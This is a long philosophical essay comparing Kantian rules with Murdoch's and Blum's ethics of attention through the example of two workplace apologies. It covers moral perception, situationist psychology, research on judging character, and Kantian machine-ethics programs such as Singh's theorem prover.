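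Reading maxims as outlooks creates an even greater problem for the universalisation test. A borrower can state his plan in a sentence and ask whether everyone could adopt it, but a host cannot state everything she is ready to notice about a visitor. She can test only a summary of her outlook, such as "make visitors welcome". Many hosts share that summary, including some who would never notice the hesitation. This reading brings Kant's picture of the person much closer to Murdoch's, but it leaves more of the person outside what his test can assess.

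### Respect as attention

Some philosophers connect Kant with Murdoch through respect. According to Carpenter, Carla Bagnoli explicitly links Kantian respect to Murdoch's attention and treats both as matters of deliberation and agency. Melissa Merritt argues that a virtuous person's respect cannot be blind to individuals, because love is as central to virtue for Kant as it is for Murdoch.

The passage about the humble man is the obvious difficulty for this reading. If respect for him is really respect for the law, any equally upright man could take his place, whereas nobody could replace D as the object of M's attention. But there Kant is discussing respect that people earn, while the *Metaphysics of Morals* describes a respect that everyone can claim. According to a passage Gregory quotes from it, when someone seems to be mistaken, this respect involves assuming that his judgement contains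 some truth, looking for that truth, and finding out what misled him.

Respecting someone in Kant's sense requires finding out what is true in what that person says, which cannot be done for people in general. Suppose Colin's client says that the lost week has ruined her year, and Colin thinks she is exaggerating. He has to find out what is true in her complaint, perhaps that she had promised the leaflets to a customer who has now gone elsewhere. He will not find that out while reading his messages, so Kant can explain what is wrong with Colin's manner without a special rule about phones.

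It is less clear that this respect amounts to attention in Murdoch's sense. Bagnoli (2011), in *The exploration of moral life*, says that Murdoch's most important question is whether and how people can become better, and that Murdoch thinks they can be morally active in contemplation that never leads to action. Carpenter is wary of attempts, including Bagnoli's, to translate Murdoch into more familiar terms, because they tend to put action and choice back at the centre. Respect gives Colin a reason to listen to his client, and would have given M a reason to be fair to D. But the respect is the same whatever they discover, and Murdoch thinks that making the discovery is much of the moral work.

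### The apology again

When the defender of rules first compared Ruth with Colin, she suggested that Colin's real maxim was to close the matter with the least trouble to himself. O'Neill's reading makes this more plausible, because Colin's words and his use of his phone can both be details of how he carries out a single policy.

Colin's manager could also check this suggestion. If this is Colin's policy, he will apologise to clients who complain and say nothing to those who have not noticed a mistake. He will lose interest once a client stops being angry, and he probably won't check the next address any more carefully. If these predictions are right, the richer maxim captures the difference between Colin and Ruth and explains why he looked at his phone.

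The defender might say instead that Colin's maxim is to apologise like someone whose mind is elsewhere. But nobody adopts such a principle, and attributing it to Colin predicts only what the client has already seen. The defender has only redescribed Colin's manner as something Colin intends. A maxim explains someone's manner only if evidence other than that manner could show that he doesn't hold the maxim.

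The case is harder if Colin sincerely wants to own up and is simply bad at attending to people. If he has never tried to improve, although clients have told him for years that he seems not to listen, the defender can say that his maxims differ from those of someone who has tried. Kant's duty to cultivate sympathy explains why that difference matters. But Colin may have tried as hard as anyone could, without much success. He and Ruth might then share every relevant maxim, and she would still notice distress that he misses.

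Evaluating maxims gives no further basis for judging Colin and Ruth, and Kant might think that is right. It would be unfair to think worse of a man for lacking a gift, and Dineen's example of Anne shows how cruel it could be. Blum would still see a moral difference between Colin and Ruth, and the client who needs someone to understand her lost week will prefer Ruth however hard Colin has tried. The Kantian answer is a fair judgment of what Colin deserves, but it leaves out something about him that matters to everyone who deals with him.

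Kant's duties of courtesy and active sympathy support the defender's suggestion that rules should cover manner, but on his view rules cannot forbid grudgingness. He argues that a command to *like* doing something contradicts itself. Someone who already likes doing it does not need the command, and someone who does it only out of respect for the command does not like doing it. Morality can therefore require people only to strive to like their duties. If Colin does all the right things grudgingly, he may still have done everything that a rule could demand of him that day.

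A defender who says that manner has no moral importance cannot cite Kant, because he makes courtesy a duty. But he also calls the social graces mere externals, so she could cite him for the milder claim that Colin's rudeness is a small fault and that his client should be slow to infer a large one from it.

If maxims are policies, the defender can describe how Ruth has changed from one to another. She used to blame colleagues to protect her own standing, and now she admits her mistakes. The old policy fails the universalisation test and the new one passes, so a Kantian can say that she acts on better principles than she used to. But the test doesn't show whether she changed because she came to care about the people she was blaming or because blaming them had begun to make her look bad. Her apologies would sound the same either way. The difference would show when admitting a mistake would harm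 her and nobody would find out if she kept quiet. A colleague of ten years may have seen her in that situation two or three times, but the client will probably never see it.

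## Whether character can be perceived, and how well people do it

The colleague of ten years might well say she can see what Ruth is like. Psychologists have studied how often people in her position are right. Some philosophers doubt that Ruth has any lasting character to see, and others accept that she does but doubt that her colleague literally sees it.

### Seeing anger and seeing wrongdoing

Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, argues that someone who watches a man slash the tyres of another person's car can literally see the wrong he does. She sees the slashing by seeing shapes, colours and movements, and she sees the wrong by seeing the slashing, because the slashing makes the act wrong. Her sense that it is wrong blends with her visual experience, and she does not infer it. To the objection that wrongness does not cause anything, Audi replies that the slashing causes her perception,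 much as the colours and shapes of a friend's face cause someone to recognise her at an airport.

Character does not fit this account well. Audi holds that a person is good because she has good governing motives and suitable beliefs to guide them, and a witness can't see motives and beliefs the way he sees a slashed tyre. Audi's example of a furious man who turns red, screams and puffs is a better model. People see the man's anger through its effects, whereas they see a wrong through what makes it wrong. Audi thinks perception can work in either direction. Ruth's character also shows through its effects, if she waits for the answer because she is concerned for the client.

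But effects can mislead, because they can have other causes. Faraci (2014), in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception*, describes Norm and Vera driving through the country when a bus cuts them off. Vera scowls and shouts, and Norm sees that she is angry. Suppose instead that Vera knew the bus was coming and is only acting. Norm will have the same experience, which suggests that his impression of anger rests on her behaviour. He can *know* that she is angry only if he already knows what her scowls usually mean. Faraci argues that moral perception works the same way. Even if people perceive wrongness, they gain knowledge from it only if they already know something about which things are wrong, and he argues that they could not have learned all of that by perception.

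Audi answers a similar objection by saying that a child may see that a stabbing is wrong before she has any general belief about stabbings. This is plausible for stabbings but much less so for character. The client can take Ruth's wait as a sign of concern only if she has some idea of why people wait, and she would judge it more accurately if she knew whether Ruth waits like that for everyone.

Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, doubts that wrongness is ever part of what people perceive. He discusses Gilbert Harman's example of someone who rounds a corner and sees hoodlums setting fire to a cat, and compares it with the case of Marie, a trained physicist. When Marie sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, it strikes her at once that a proton has gone by. She doesn't work this out, but she may still see only the trail and judge from her training that a proton made it. Väyrynen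 thinks the person who sees the burning cat makes a similar judgement out of habit. Her moral beliefs have also shaped her feelings, so the judgement and the revulsion arrive together and seem like part of the scene. He prefers this explanation because it relies only on inferences, habits and feelings, which any account of the mind has to include.

Audi can resist this in the case of the cat, since he thinks people often form directly a belief they could have reached by steps. For character, Väyrynen's account is much better. A person's character is a pattern over years, so the colleague could not hear it in one afternoon. If Ruth says "I should have checked" and the colleague knows at once that she means it, the colleague is relying on ten years of working together, as Marie relies on her training in physics. The colleague's judgement can be reliable without being perception in the strict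 sense, though it would feel just as immediate if those years had taught her a prejudice. Manner may be different, because a grudging tone lasts only as long as the apology, and people may hear it as directly as they see anger.

Getting to know people can also change someone's moral beliefs. Sarah McGrath, whom Faraci discusses, imagines a woman, Alice, who believes on the authority of scripture that homosexuality is wrong. Alice gets to know the couple next door, Bob and Chuck, and comes to think there is nothing wrong with their relationship, although none of her principles implies this. McGrath thinks people sometimes gain moral knowledge by perception in this way. Faraci questions whether McGrath can just stipulate that Alice is not relying on ordinary facts about the couple. Wodak (2019), in *Moral perception, inference, and intuition*, argues that people who explain moral knowledge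 by inference can answer McGrath's objections. On either view, Alice learned about her neighbours gradually, as people usually learn what someone is like.

### Admiration as a guide

Kant's involuntary respect for the humble man suggests that feelings might reveal character, and Matey argues in *The Perception of Virtue* that they do. She thinks fear of a spider represents it as dangerous. The fear resembles perception, in her view, because it can persist in someone who knows the spider is harmless, just as an optical illusion persists when the viewer knows it is an illusion. She thinks liking, respect and love similarly represent a person as valuable. Since people's own character affects whom they admire, Matey concludes that becoming more virtuous can make someone better at perceiving virtue in others.

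Jennifer Lyn Wright, in the *Review Journal of Political Philosophy* (Wisnewski, 2007), agrees that moral perception is more than a metaphor but denies that it is a feeling. Suppose Joan sees some boys kicking an old, defenseless dog. She disapproves because she sees that they are being cruel, so she cannot be perceiving the cruelty through her disapproval. On Wright's view, the colleague admires Ruth because she has already noticed something good in her.

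Matey's evidence does not settle whether people can perceive character. In one study she cites, researchers paired photographs of strangers with good, bad or neutral traits, and participants wanted to be friends with the people given good ones. Because the researchers had assigned the traits, the participants were not detecting anyone's character. In another study, members of a rowing team rated each other at the beginning and end of 18 months for talent, effort, physical attractiveness and how much they liked each other. The ratings were correlated, and good team players were even rated as more attractive. If people find a teammate better-looking because they like her, they may also think she is kinder than she is.

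### Students in a hurry

Harman and another philosopher, John Doris, raise a more basic doubt. They are the leading defenders of situationism, the view that few if any people have traits like honesty or compassion that hold across very different situations. On this view, people have narrower traits, such as being honest in exams, and small changes in their circumstances can greatly change what they do. Psychologists have debated a similar argument, which W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate* summarises. The argument is that a person's traits predict her behaviour only weakly, so situations must matter more than traits, and people are wrong to see each other as so consistent.

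Situationists often cite *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973), an experiment on students training for the ministry. Darley and Batson gave 67 students at Princeton Theological Seminary a questionnaire about their religion, and later asked 47 of them to come in and record a short talk. Some had to talk about jobs for seminary students and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass a wounded man and a Samaritan stops to help. An assistant then sent each student to the building next door. He told some that they were late, some to go straight over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed an accomplice of the experimenters slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned.

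Darley and Batson left seven students out of the analysis, four of them because they had become suspicious. Academy 4SC's *The Good Samaritan Experiment* gives the percentage who helped in each group, and with 40 students the numbers work out as follows:

| What the assistant said | Students who offered some help |
|---|---|
| There are a few minutes to spare | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Go straight over | 10 of 22 (45%) |
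| You're late | 1 of 10 (10%) |

People who prepared a talk on the Good Samaritan were not significantly more likely to help than people who prepared a talk on another subject. Answers to the questionnaire about religion also did not predict who would help.

The result is striking, but the contrast between the first and last groups rests on 18 people. The result is also weak evidence against the existence of character traits. Westra points out in *Getting to know you* that the study compares group averages and could not measure stable differences between individuals. Each student passed the doorway only once. Heavy rain makes almost everyone drive more slowly, but some people are still more careful drivers than others, and identifying them would require watching the same people on many days.

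Hurry may also have changed what the students thought they ought to do. According to Academy 4SC, Darley and Batson suggested that students who walked on felt a conflicting obligation to help the experimenters by arriving on time. If so, traits may show in how people understand a situation as well as in what they do. One student may think of the man in the doorway, while another, who may be just as conscientious, thinks of the people he is keeping waiting. Darley and Batson also made the man hard to read by having him look as if he might be drunk or even dangerous. They tried to separate students who had not noticed that he might need help from those who noticed but didn't help, partly by asking them afterwards when they had last seen someone in need. This difference would matter to Blum, because only the first group failed to see that the man might need help.

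The students' type of religiosity did not predict whether they would help, but it was related to how they helped if they stopped. Some only asked whether the man was all right. Others refused to leave him or insisted on taking him for coffee or to the infirmary, although he had said that he only needed to rest. Because so few students helped, this is only weak evidence that people's character may show in how they act even when it does not predict what they will do.

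### Traits as averages

Westra replies to situationism more generally by comparing traits to climate and single acts to weather. A moderately extraverted woman may act like an extreme introvert one day and an extreme extravert another, but her average behaviour will be much the same from month to month. Her behaviour on one day is therefore a poor guide to her behaviour on the next, although the trait is real. He gives the same answer to a 1928 finding that people who were honest in one situation were not especially likely to be honest in another. He also cites evidence that five broad dimensions of personality, known as the Big Five, predict job performance, health and length of life.

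This is a good answer to anyone who denies that people differ in lasting ways, but it is weaker evidence that people have virtues. None of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) is simply honesty or justice, though agreeableness includes altruism and modesty. An average can also hide what matters most, since a man who is kind to nearly everyone but cruel to people who depend on him may have a respectable average. Ruth may be seriously tempted to hide a mistake only once in several years, so her average over ordinary weeks is little evidence of what she would do then. Situationists could accept Westra's averages and still doubt that many people are compassionate even when they are running late.

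### Quick decisions and quick judgements

Even if people have real traits, others may be bad at detecting them. Kant thought motives were hidden, and the psychologists Gilbert and Malone write that nobody can observe character or motive. People have to infer them, and they often do it too fast. In a 1977 experiment that Westra describes, Lee Ross and colleagues randomly assigned some people to write difficult quiz questions and others to answer them. Observers generally rated the questioners as more intelligent, although writing the questions would have made anybody look clever. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character and overlook the situation. Colin's client makes this error if she blames his character when he glances at his phone because of his daughter's operation.

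The speed of a decision affects these judgements too. *How quick decisions illuminate moral character*, by Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro, reports two experiments in which people thought worse of someone who made an immoral decision quickly than of someone who made it slowly, and especially well of someone who made a moral decision quickly. In one scenario, as Mullen explains in *Replication of How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, the characters find a wallet and decide whether to return it. The idea was that speed signals certainty, so someone who returns the wallet at once seems never to have been tempted to keep it.

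Whether speed counts for or against a person therefore depends on what she decides, as Dancy might expect. But the short rule that speed strengthens whatever impression the decision makes seems to cover both cases.

These results support the critics of rule-based ethics on one point, because people who judge an act also consider how the person did it. The results do not show that people are right to do so. The people in the wallet story are fictional, so nobody can check whether the quick one was more honest. In real life, a woman might hesitate because her children are hungry, and some people are slow about everything. Testing whether speed is a good sign of character would require recording how fast real people decide and then tracking how honestly they behave. The participants also read about the speed instead of observing it, so the experiments do not test whether people can perceive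 manner for themselves.

### Faces and acquaintances

According to the research Westra reviews, people attribute traits to a stranger's face after seeing it for a tenth of a second. They tend to find large, wide-set eyes trustworthy and small, narrow-set eyes untrustworthy, and to think attractive people are more extraverted. People can also infer a trait from a single sentence about someone. Todorov and Uleman showed people faces paired with sentences, such as one about a woman who solved the murder halfway through a book. Afterwards, people were especially likely to falsely remember reading a word like "clever" with her face.

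Observers can agree about such impressions and all be wrong. If everyone distrusts narrow-set eyes, they will agree about a man who has them, but their agreement is evidence of a shared habit, not of his dishonesty. A photograph also shows very little of how someone comes across face to face. Westra compares testing people's judgement on so little information to giving them a hearing test at a metal concert.

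Westra has better evidence about people who know each other. In a typical study, a woman fills in a personality questionnaire about herself, others fill it in about her, and researchers measure how well the answers match. He reports a meta-analysis in which Connelly and Ones combined 263 samples, covering judgements of 44,178 people. Agreement was strongest for spouses and dating partners, then for family and friends, and then for colleagues and casual acquaintances. Strangers did relatively well on extraversion, which is easy to see, while knowing someone intimately helped most with less visible traits such as agreeableness. So a client might soon tell whether Colin is outgoing, but his wife could judge much better whether he is kind.

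Westra gives several reasons to think that these judges are tracking something real, though agreement could be misleading here too. Spouses agree more than strangers do, which would not be the case if judges merely shared stereotypes. The longer someone has known a person, the better she can tell how that person differs from the average. A sibling's and a spouse's ratings of the same woman tend to match even though they see her in different situations, which would be surprising if each had learned only how she behaves with them. And for traits that people are proud or ashamed of, such as intelligence, other people's ratings can be better than a person's own at predicting how her life will go.

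These arguments make it hard to believe that people who are close are generally wrong about each other, but they leave more room for error about moral character. A husband may have accepted his wife's flattering account of herself, so that his answers about her partly repeat her own. Westra also notes that people's ratings of someone predict her individual acts less well than they match other people's ratings of her, though he expects this because people's behavior varies so much from day to day. He also mentions that the bewildered friends and relatives of violent criminals say you can never really know a person.

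Noticing more would not prevent all of these mistakes. *Accurate Personality Judgment* describes the Realistic Accuracy Model, according to which people judge a trait accurately when relevant behaviour is available to them, they detect it and they use it correctly. Colin's client detects his glance at the phone, but she may still misread it. Philosophers who write about moral perception often concentrate on noticing, but observers in the quiz experiment drew the wrong conclusion from something they had all seen.

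### Better or worse

Recognising that someone has changed takes still more evidence. Nadav Klein and Ed O'Brien reported in 2016 that observers need more evidence to decide that someone has changed for the better than for the worse. Ruth's colleagues might therefore have kept distrusting her for a year after she stopped blaming them, although a few bad weeks would have been enough to change their minds about someone they liked.

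Their caution would be partly reasonable, because people often gain by seeming better than they are and rarely by seeming worse, so good behaviour is easier to explain away. Westra allows that a single act, such as torturing a puppy, can be strong evidence of a trait if it is both unusual and revealing. It is hard to think of an everyday good deed that reveals as much. If traits are like climate, moral progress is a shift in average behaviour, and one good week doesn't prove it, just as a mild week in January doesn't prove that winters are getting warmer. But too much caution is unfair to someone who has changed. An experiment that measures how much evidence people demand cannot show whether they demand too much. To judge that, researchers would need to know how often people who behave well for a year go back to their old ways.

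Studies of agreement between acquaintances do not answer this either, because old friends can agree about what someone used to be like. Five colleagues who all remember Ruth blaming them might give her almost identical ratings that are years out of date. Westra thinks people learn someone's character by predicting what she will do and correcting their picture of her when they are wrong. This works only if she has chances to surprise them. If her colleagues now check every order themselves, so that Ruth never has a mistake to admit, they will go on thinking of her as they always have. Someone who joined the firm last month has no old picture of Ruth to correct and might judge her present character better, but would not know that she had changed.

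## Rule-based machines and the problem of describing the case

A machine that applied Kant's test to Ruth would have no earlier impression of her to correct, but its only information about her would be what somebody had given it. Several researchers in machine ethics, the effort to build systems that can make moral decisions, have tried to design such a machine.

### Why Kant appealed to programmers

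Powers (2011, first published 2006) argues in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* that rule-based theories suit machines because they generate rules for action, which computers can handle. Kant's universalisation test looks especially suitable because it is a procedure that takes a maxim and returns a verdict. Singh (2022) writes in *Automated Kantian Ethics* that a Kantian program also needs less information about the world than one that works out the consequences of every act.

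In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) favors the test because it contains no list of forbidden acts. A program with a built-in rule against harming people would forbid a surgeon from cutting into a willing patient until someone added an exception for surgery, and there would always be more exceptions to add.

Powers does not expect the machine to be moral in the way people can be. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* he asks whether it could produce a "simulacrum of ethical deliberation", and adds that a great many humans may do no better. Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, object that a Kantian agent must be free to choose, whereas a program follows commands a programmer chose to please its users. They are right about Kant, and this is a reason not to give the machine moral credit, but it could still correctly determine whether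 a maxim passes the test.

### Consistency, common sense and coherence

Powers considers three accounts of how the test works, and each would need a different kind of program.

He calls the simplest "mere consistency", in which the machine deduces what it may do from a set of facts. For the lying promise, the facts might be that everyone who needs money makes false promises, that lenders know this, and that nobody lends to someone they don't believe. The machine could then derive that the promise would not get the man his money, which contradicts his plan.

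Simple deduction is unreliable when principles have exceptions. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, reports an example from Powers. Kant's argument against suicide out of self-love relies on the additional principle that the purpose of self-love is to further life. Powers thinks such principles generally hold but allow exceptions, perhaps for someone who gives up her life to save people she loves.

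What Powers calls "commonsense practical reasoning" handles this with non-monotonic logic, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. In ordinary logic, adding a fact never removes one. A program that is given the fact that Ruth promised to deliver an order on Friday concludes that she should deliver it, and withdraws the conclusion when the fact that the client has cancelled is added. So a computer can handle the kind of variation Dancy describes, provided somebody has specified which facts defeat a promise.

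The remaining account, "coherency", treats moral deliberation like belief revision, the study of how to change a set of beliefs when a new one conflicts with it. A machine built this way would presumably compare each new maxim with those it had already accepted and sometimes give up an old one. Its principles could then change, though not necessarily for the better, since a bigot's new maxims may fit well with his old ones.

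*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) surveys this work and reports that all three ideas had remained abstract and unimplemented. None of them explains where the machine gets its maxim.

### Singh's theorem prover

Two years later Singh published a working program. It follows O'Neill in representing a maxim as circumstances, an act and a goal. In the lying promise, for example, the circumstances are being short of cash, the act is a false promise to repay a loan, and the goal is easy money. Singh wrote the program in Isabelle, software that searches for proofs and checks them, and used a logic that can express statements of the form "A is obligatory in context B".

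She then added Kant's test as an axiom. Her version follows the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who thinks a maxim fails if acting on it would no longer achieve its goal once everybody did so. In words, the definitions are:

- A person *wills* a maxim if she does the act in every possible situation where the circumstances hold.
- The maxim is *effective* for her if the goal comes about when she wills the maxim, and not otherwise.
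- The maxim is *not universalisable* if it would not be effective for her when everyone willed it.
- If a well-formed maxim is not universalisable, nobody may act on it.

A maxim is well formed if its circumstances do not already contain the act or the goal. "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast" is badly formed and gives no guidance. A computer helped Singh understand Kant in a small but real way when she discovered that the axiom leads to contradictions without this condition. She says philosophers had not discussed the condition.

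Singh's main demonstration concerns lies and jokes. Both involve saying something false, but only the liar's goal requires someone to believe it. She also gives the program the fact that if everyone speaks falsely about something, nobody will believe what they say about it. The program then proves that lying is wrong and joking is permissible.

She also applies the program to the case of a murderer who comes to the door asking for his victim. Korsgaard argues that you may lie to him because he is hiding his purpose and so is a liar himself. The program proves that the lie is permissible, but Singh comments in the code that the proof does not use the common-sense assumptions she took from Korsgaard, because they are too weak to generate a prohibition. The result therefore agrees with Korsgaard's conclusion but does not test her argument.

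Singh tested the program for eight properties that a Kantian theory should have, such as never producing contradictory obligations, and it had all eight. Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation of Kant had two, and the underlying logic without Kant's test had none. But Singh chose the properties and checked for them as she developed the program, so the results show that it does what she intended, not that it judges well.

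Singh acknowledges that before anyone could use the program, something would have to turn real situations into maxims. She imagines a military drone whose maxim is to bomb a factory next to a hospital in order to end a war soon. Somebody has to decide that the hospital belongs in the description, and Singh says this decision depends on social context. If the description may include anything, people can tailor it to get the verdict they want. In Singh's example, a man resolves to lie for easy money whenever his name is John Doe. His maxim passes the test because hardly anyone has that name. Singh would like to exclude the name as morally irrelevant, but she has no definition of relevance.

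### Olson's version

Olson extends Singh's work with a logic and written proofs rather than a working program. To prevent tailoring, the logic leaves out circumstances and treats a maxim as an act and a purpose. Suppose Karli wants to get money for travel by falsely promising to repay Jan. Replacing the names with variables gives the law that everyone who wants money for travel makes a false promise to someone. Olson then supposes that Karli wills both this law and her plan, and derives a contradiction. Karli would be willing a world in which false promises do not get people money, while counting on hers to do so.

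One of the background assumptions the proof depends on is that people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones. This is false, because people still lend money even though some borrowers make false promises. Olson acknowledges that promising survives the occasional broken promise, and plans to add terms like "few" and "most" to the logic.

Another proof shows that Karli may not refuse to help anyone in order to have more leisure. Olson infers that she must help somebody. But the logic attaches obligations to purposes as well as acts, so the proof establishes a duty to help somebody *in order to have leisure*. Kant would not recognise this as the duty to help others. The mistake matters because Olson wants machines to consider whether people do the right thing for the right reason.

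Olson also assumes that maxims are already properly described. If someone described Karli's murder of Jan only as destroying a collection of cells, her maxim might count as permissible. This is the problem of Anscombe's man at the pump. Olson accepts that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement.

### The apology as data

In Singh's format, the two apologies look like this:

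| Field | Ruth | Colin |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | My mistake has harmed a client | My mistake has harmed a client |
| Act | Apologise to the client | Apologise to the client |
| Goal | Own up to the mistake | Own up to the mistake |
| Verdict | Permissible | Permissible |

The maxim passes here for the same reason it passed Kant's own test. The program receives the same entries for Ruth and Colin, so it must treat them alike, whatever background facts the programmer supplies.

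A programmer could add a field for manner and enter "attentive" for Ruth and "offhand" for Colin, along with the fact that nobody takes an offhand apology as owning up. The program could then forbid Colin's apology and permit Ruth's, but only because the programmer had entered "offhand".

Colin would not enter it himself, because Singh defines a maxim as a principle the person understands himself to be acting on, and Colin thinks he is simply apologising. The client could enter it, but only after noticing the phone and deciding that it showed indifference to her. If a camera recorded instead that Colin looked at his phone for four seconds, the programmer would need a rule for inferring offhandness from the length of the look. That rule would count against a man waiting for news of his daughter's operation, so the programmer would have to add an exception for him, and then for others. At some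 point, somebody who can recognise an offhand apology has to decide whether this was one.

Ruth's past raises a different problem. The programmer could record that she blamed colleagues for years, but the same form could also record an irrelevant detail such as John Doe's name, and the program can't tell which detail matters. It also can't tell whether her past makes today's apology more admirable or more suspicious. Her presence is even harder to record, because separate fields for her jokes and silences would produce only a list, as separate rules of salience did.

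The program could still be useful to someone who has already perceived these things. Suppose Colin's manager enters "offhand" for both Colin and Ruth and then excuses only Ruth, whom he likes. The program would give the same verdict on both and so expose his favouritism. Kant's test is supposed to detect exceptions people make for themselves, and it could equally detect those they make for their friends.

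### Recognising a person

Another way to fill in the form is to let a second machine do it. Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson propose this (John Hooker is not the Brad Hooker who wrote about the two farmers). A neural network, which learns from examples, would supply facts about the world, and a logical program would then apply moral principles to them. They keep the two apart because they think nobody can derive what people ought to do from observing what people actually do. McDonald summarises their three principles:

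- **Generalisation.** The person can rationally believe that she could carry out her plan in a world where everyone had the same plan.
- **Autonomy.** She can rationally believe that her plan is consistent with everyone else's plans.
- **Utility.** She can rationally believe that no other act open to her would do more good.

Stealing a watch fails the generalisation principle, because if everyone stole watches, shops would guard them too well.

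McDonald finds the principles both too strict and too lax. They would forbid a party guest to take the last slice of brie if another guest wanted it, because doing so spoils the other's plan, but McDonald sees nothing wrong with taking it. He also imagines a society in which everyone agrees that a self-driving car about to crash may veer towards pedestrians if there are fewer of them than there are passengers. All three principles allow this, but McDonald thinks it wrongs the pedestrians by treating them merely as means.

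McDonald concludes that the machine also needs Kant's formula of humanity but could not apply it. Perfect object recognition might distinguish humans from everything else, but "person" is a moral concept that philosophers still dispute. Telling whether someone treats a person *merely* as a means also requires what he calls ethical insight, which neither the network nor the logic supplies.

The designer can instruct the machine to count every human being as a person, much as the law does. This is a good answer, though it would leave some disputes about animals unsettled. A machine with that instruction would do better than the people of the slave-owning town, who had every opportunity for insight and did not use it.

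She has much less to say about treating people merely as means. McDonald's own example is doubtful, because the passengers would be just as safe if the car veered onto an empty pavement, so it is not clear that they are *using* the pedestrians at all. If philosophers can disagree about a case they have described in full, a network that identifies cars and pedestrians will not resolve the disagreement. The case of the bus passenger and her driver is harder, because whether she treats him merely as a means depends on whether she would help him if he collapsed, and on most days nothing happens that would show this.

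McDonald also doubted that a machine could imagine a world in which everyone steals watches. His point about insight does not depend on this doubt, which is outdated now that a language model can readily describe such a world.

### Where rules may be enough

In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) goes further than McDonald. He uses "moral sensitivity" to mean the practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally and how they matter. He argues that nobody can write this skill down as a complete set of rules, although he stops short of Dancy's particularism.

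Graff's example is a robot that reminds an elderly patient to take his medicine. The patient refuses. Should the robot tell his family? It depends on whether he can still make rational decisions and on what his family is like. A programmer might write a rule that the robot should tell them if they are appropriately concerned about his health. But families show concern through what they say, their tone of voice, how often they visit and much else, and Graff thinks no set of rules could cover it all.

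A defender of rules can accept that every family is different and still reject this conclusion. Herman's rule about promises covers shoelaces and library books without mentioning either, and a rule about concern could also cover a unique family. That rule would be short, but someone would still have to recognise concern to apply it, so Graff's argument works against a machine that has only the rules.

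People are also imperfect, and the robot might make fewer mistakes than a tired nurse. Graff replies that people can learn from correction. If someone has hurt a friend, we can ask her how she would feel in his place, and the answer may make her more careful with everyone. A programmer can correct a rule-based machine only by adding another rule, which fixes one kind of mistake. This is an advantage for people, though Theresa could accept correction about Julio's leg and keep missing other people's pain.

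Graff does not want to ban such machines. He thinks they may suit parts of public life where officials should act impersonally and without individual discretion. Disaster triage is his best example, since many countries already use checklists or decision trees to decide which patients to treat when there are too many. A doctor who took account of a patient's charm would be doing something wrong. People have good reason to want manner and presence left out of such decisions, so it is no objection that rules omit them.

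Being public is not enough, however. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, mostly over innocent administrative errors. Several politicians and journalists partly blamed officials' reliance on checklists and algorithms. Graff points out that it is hard to write general rules for telling whether a mistake was malicious. The client would face the same problem if she wondered whether Ruth had sent the order to the wrong address on purpose.

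He also accepts that self-driving cars could be worth having if they save many lives, even though driving may call for discretion and the cars will sometimes make moral mistakes that a good driver would not. So a machine's lack of moral sensitivity is a reason for caution, but other reasons can outweigh it.

### Whose advice it is

Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that there would be something wrong with a moral machine even if its verdicts were correct. In the paper's example, Adam's father is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app that predicts what a panel of ethics experts would advise, does what it suggests and sleeps well.

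Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate interest on a mortgage. Brian is sensible, but Adam has hardly thought at all. Sparrow, following the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, explains the difference by saying that moral dilemmas belong to particular people. Anyone could do Brian's sum for him, but Adam has to decide for himself what to do about his father, and he cannot blame the app if he later feels remorse.

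Sparrow also argues that moral advice gets part of its weight from the adviser's life. If a woman who once made the same decision about her own father tells Adam to take his time, he has reason to listen, though the same words would be banal on a tea towel. Such people "stand behind" their words, and their faces and voices help to show it. A machine has no life of the right sort and no expressive face, so Sparrow thinks it can be neither wise nor foolish.

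If Sparrow is right, Ruth's past gives her apology something that Colin's lacks, as it did on Murdoch's view, and nothing entered for the act or the goal in Singh's form could capture it.

But Sparrow insists that moral questions have right and wrong answers, so an adviser without moral authority can still give Adam the right one, whatever life she has led. Adam could also use the app without deferring to it. The app might prompt him to consider whether his father ever talked about living with a disability, and this could be a good question even if no person vouched for it. Sparrow accepts that a book can help someone think about a dilemma, and that facts about his father's prospects could help Adam. His argument is convincing against letting a machine decide for us, but much less convincing against letting it point something out.

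Sparrow's reliance on faces and voices raises another problem. A swindler may have a very expressive face, while Anne, the autistic girl who broke the CD, may not show her classmates the regret she feels. Sparrow is probably right that people usually trust what they see in each other's faces. But if they made that trust a condition of taking someone seriously about morality, they would exclude some people as well as machines.

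### Learning from examples

Dancy suggested that a machine might learn to tell right from wrong without any rules. In 2006 Marcello Guarini, inspired by Dancy's particularism, trained a neural network on the moral intuitions of 60 college students about a set of cases. Training adjusts the connections between the network's simple units until its outputs match the examples, much as Churchland thinks a child forms a prototype of cruelty. Graff reports that the network classified new cases with some accuracy.

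A larger network could avoid part of the problem with the apology by learning from video of people apologising. Video would already include Colin's voice and eye movements, so nobody would have to enter "offhand" each time. But people would still have to label which apologies in the training examples were offhand, and the network would learn to repeat their mistakes. Video of Colin apologising also wouldn't show that his daughter was in surgery.

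Graff mainly worries that a network can learn the wrong pattern from correct examples. Any finite set of examples fits countless patterns, a point he takes from Wittgenstein. Suppose the patient with the robot must avoid gluten, and the robot learns from examples to stop him buying bread. When a shop starts selling gluten-free bread, the robot stops him buying that too, because it learned to respond to anything that looks like bread. A person would have understood that the purpose was to protect his health.

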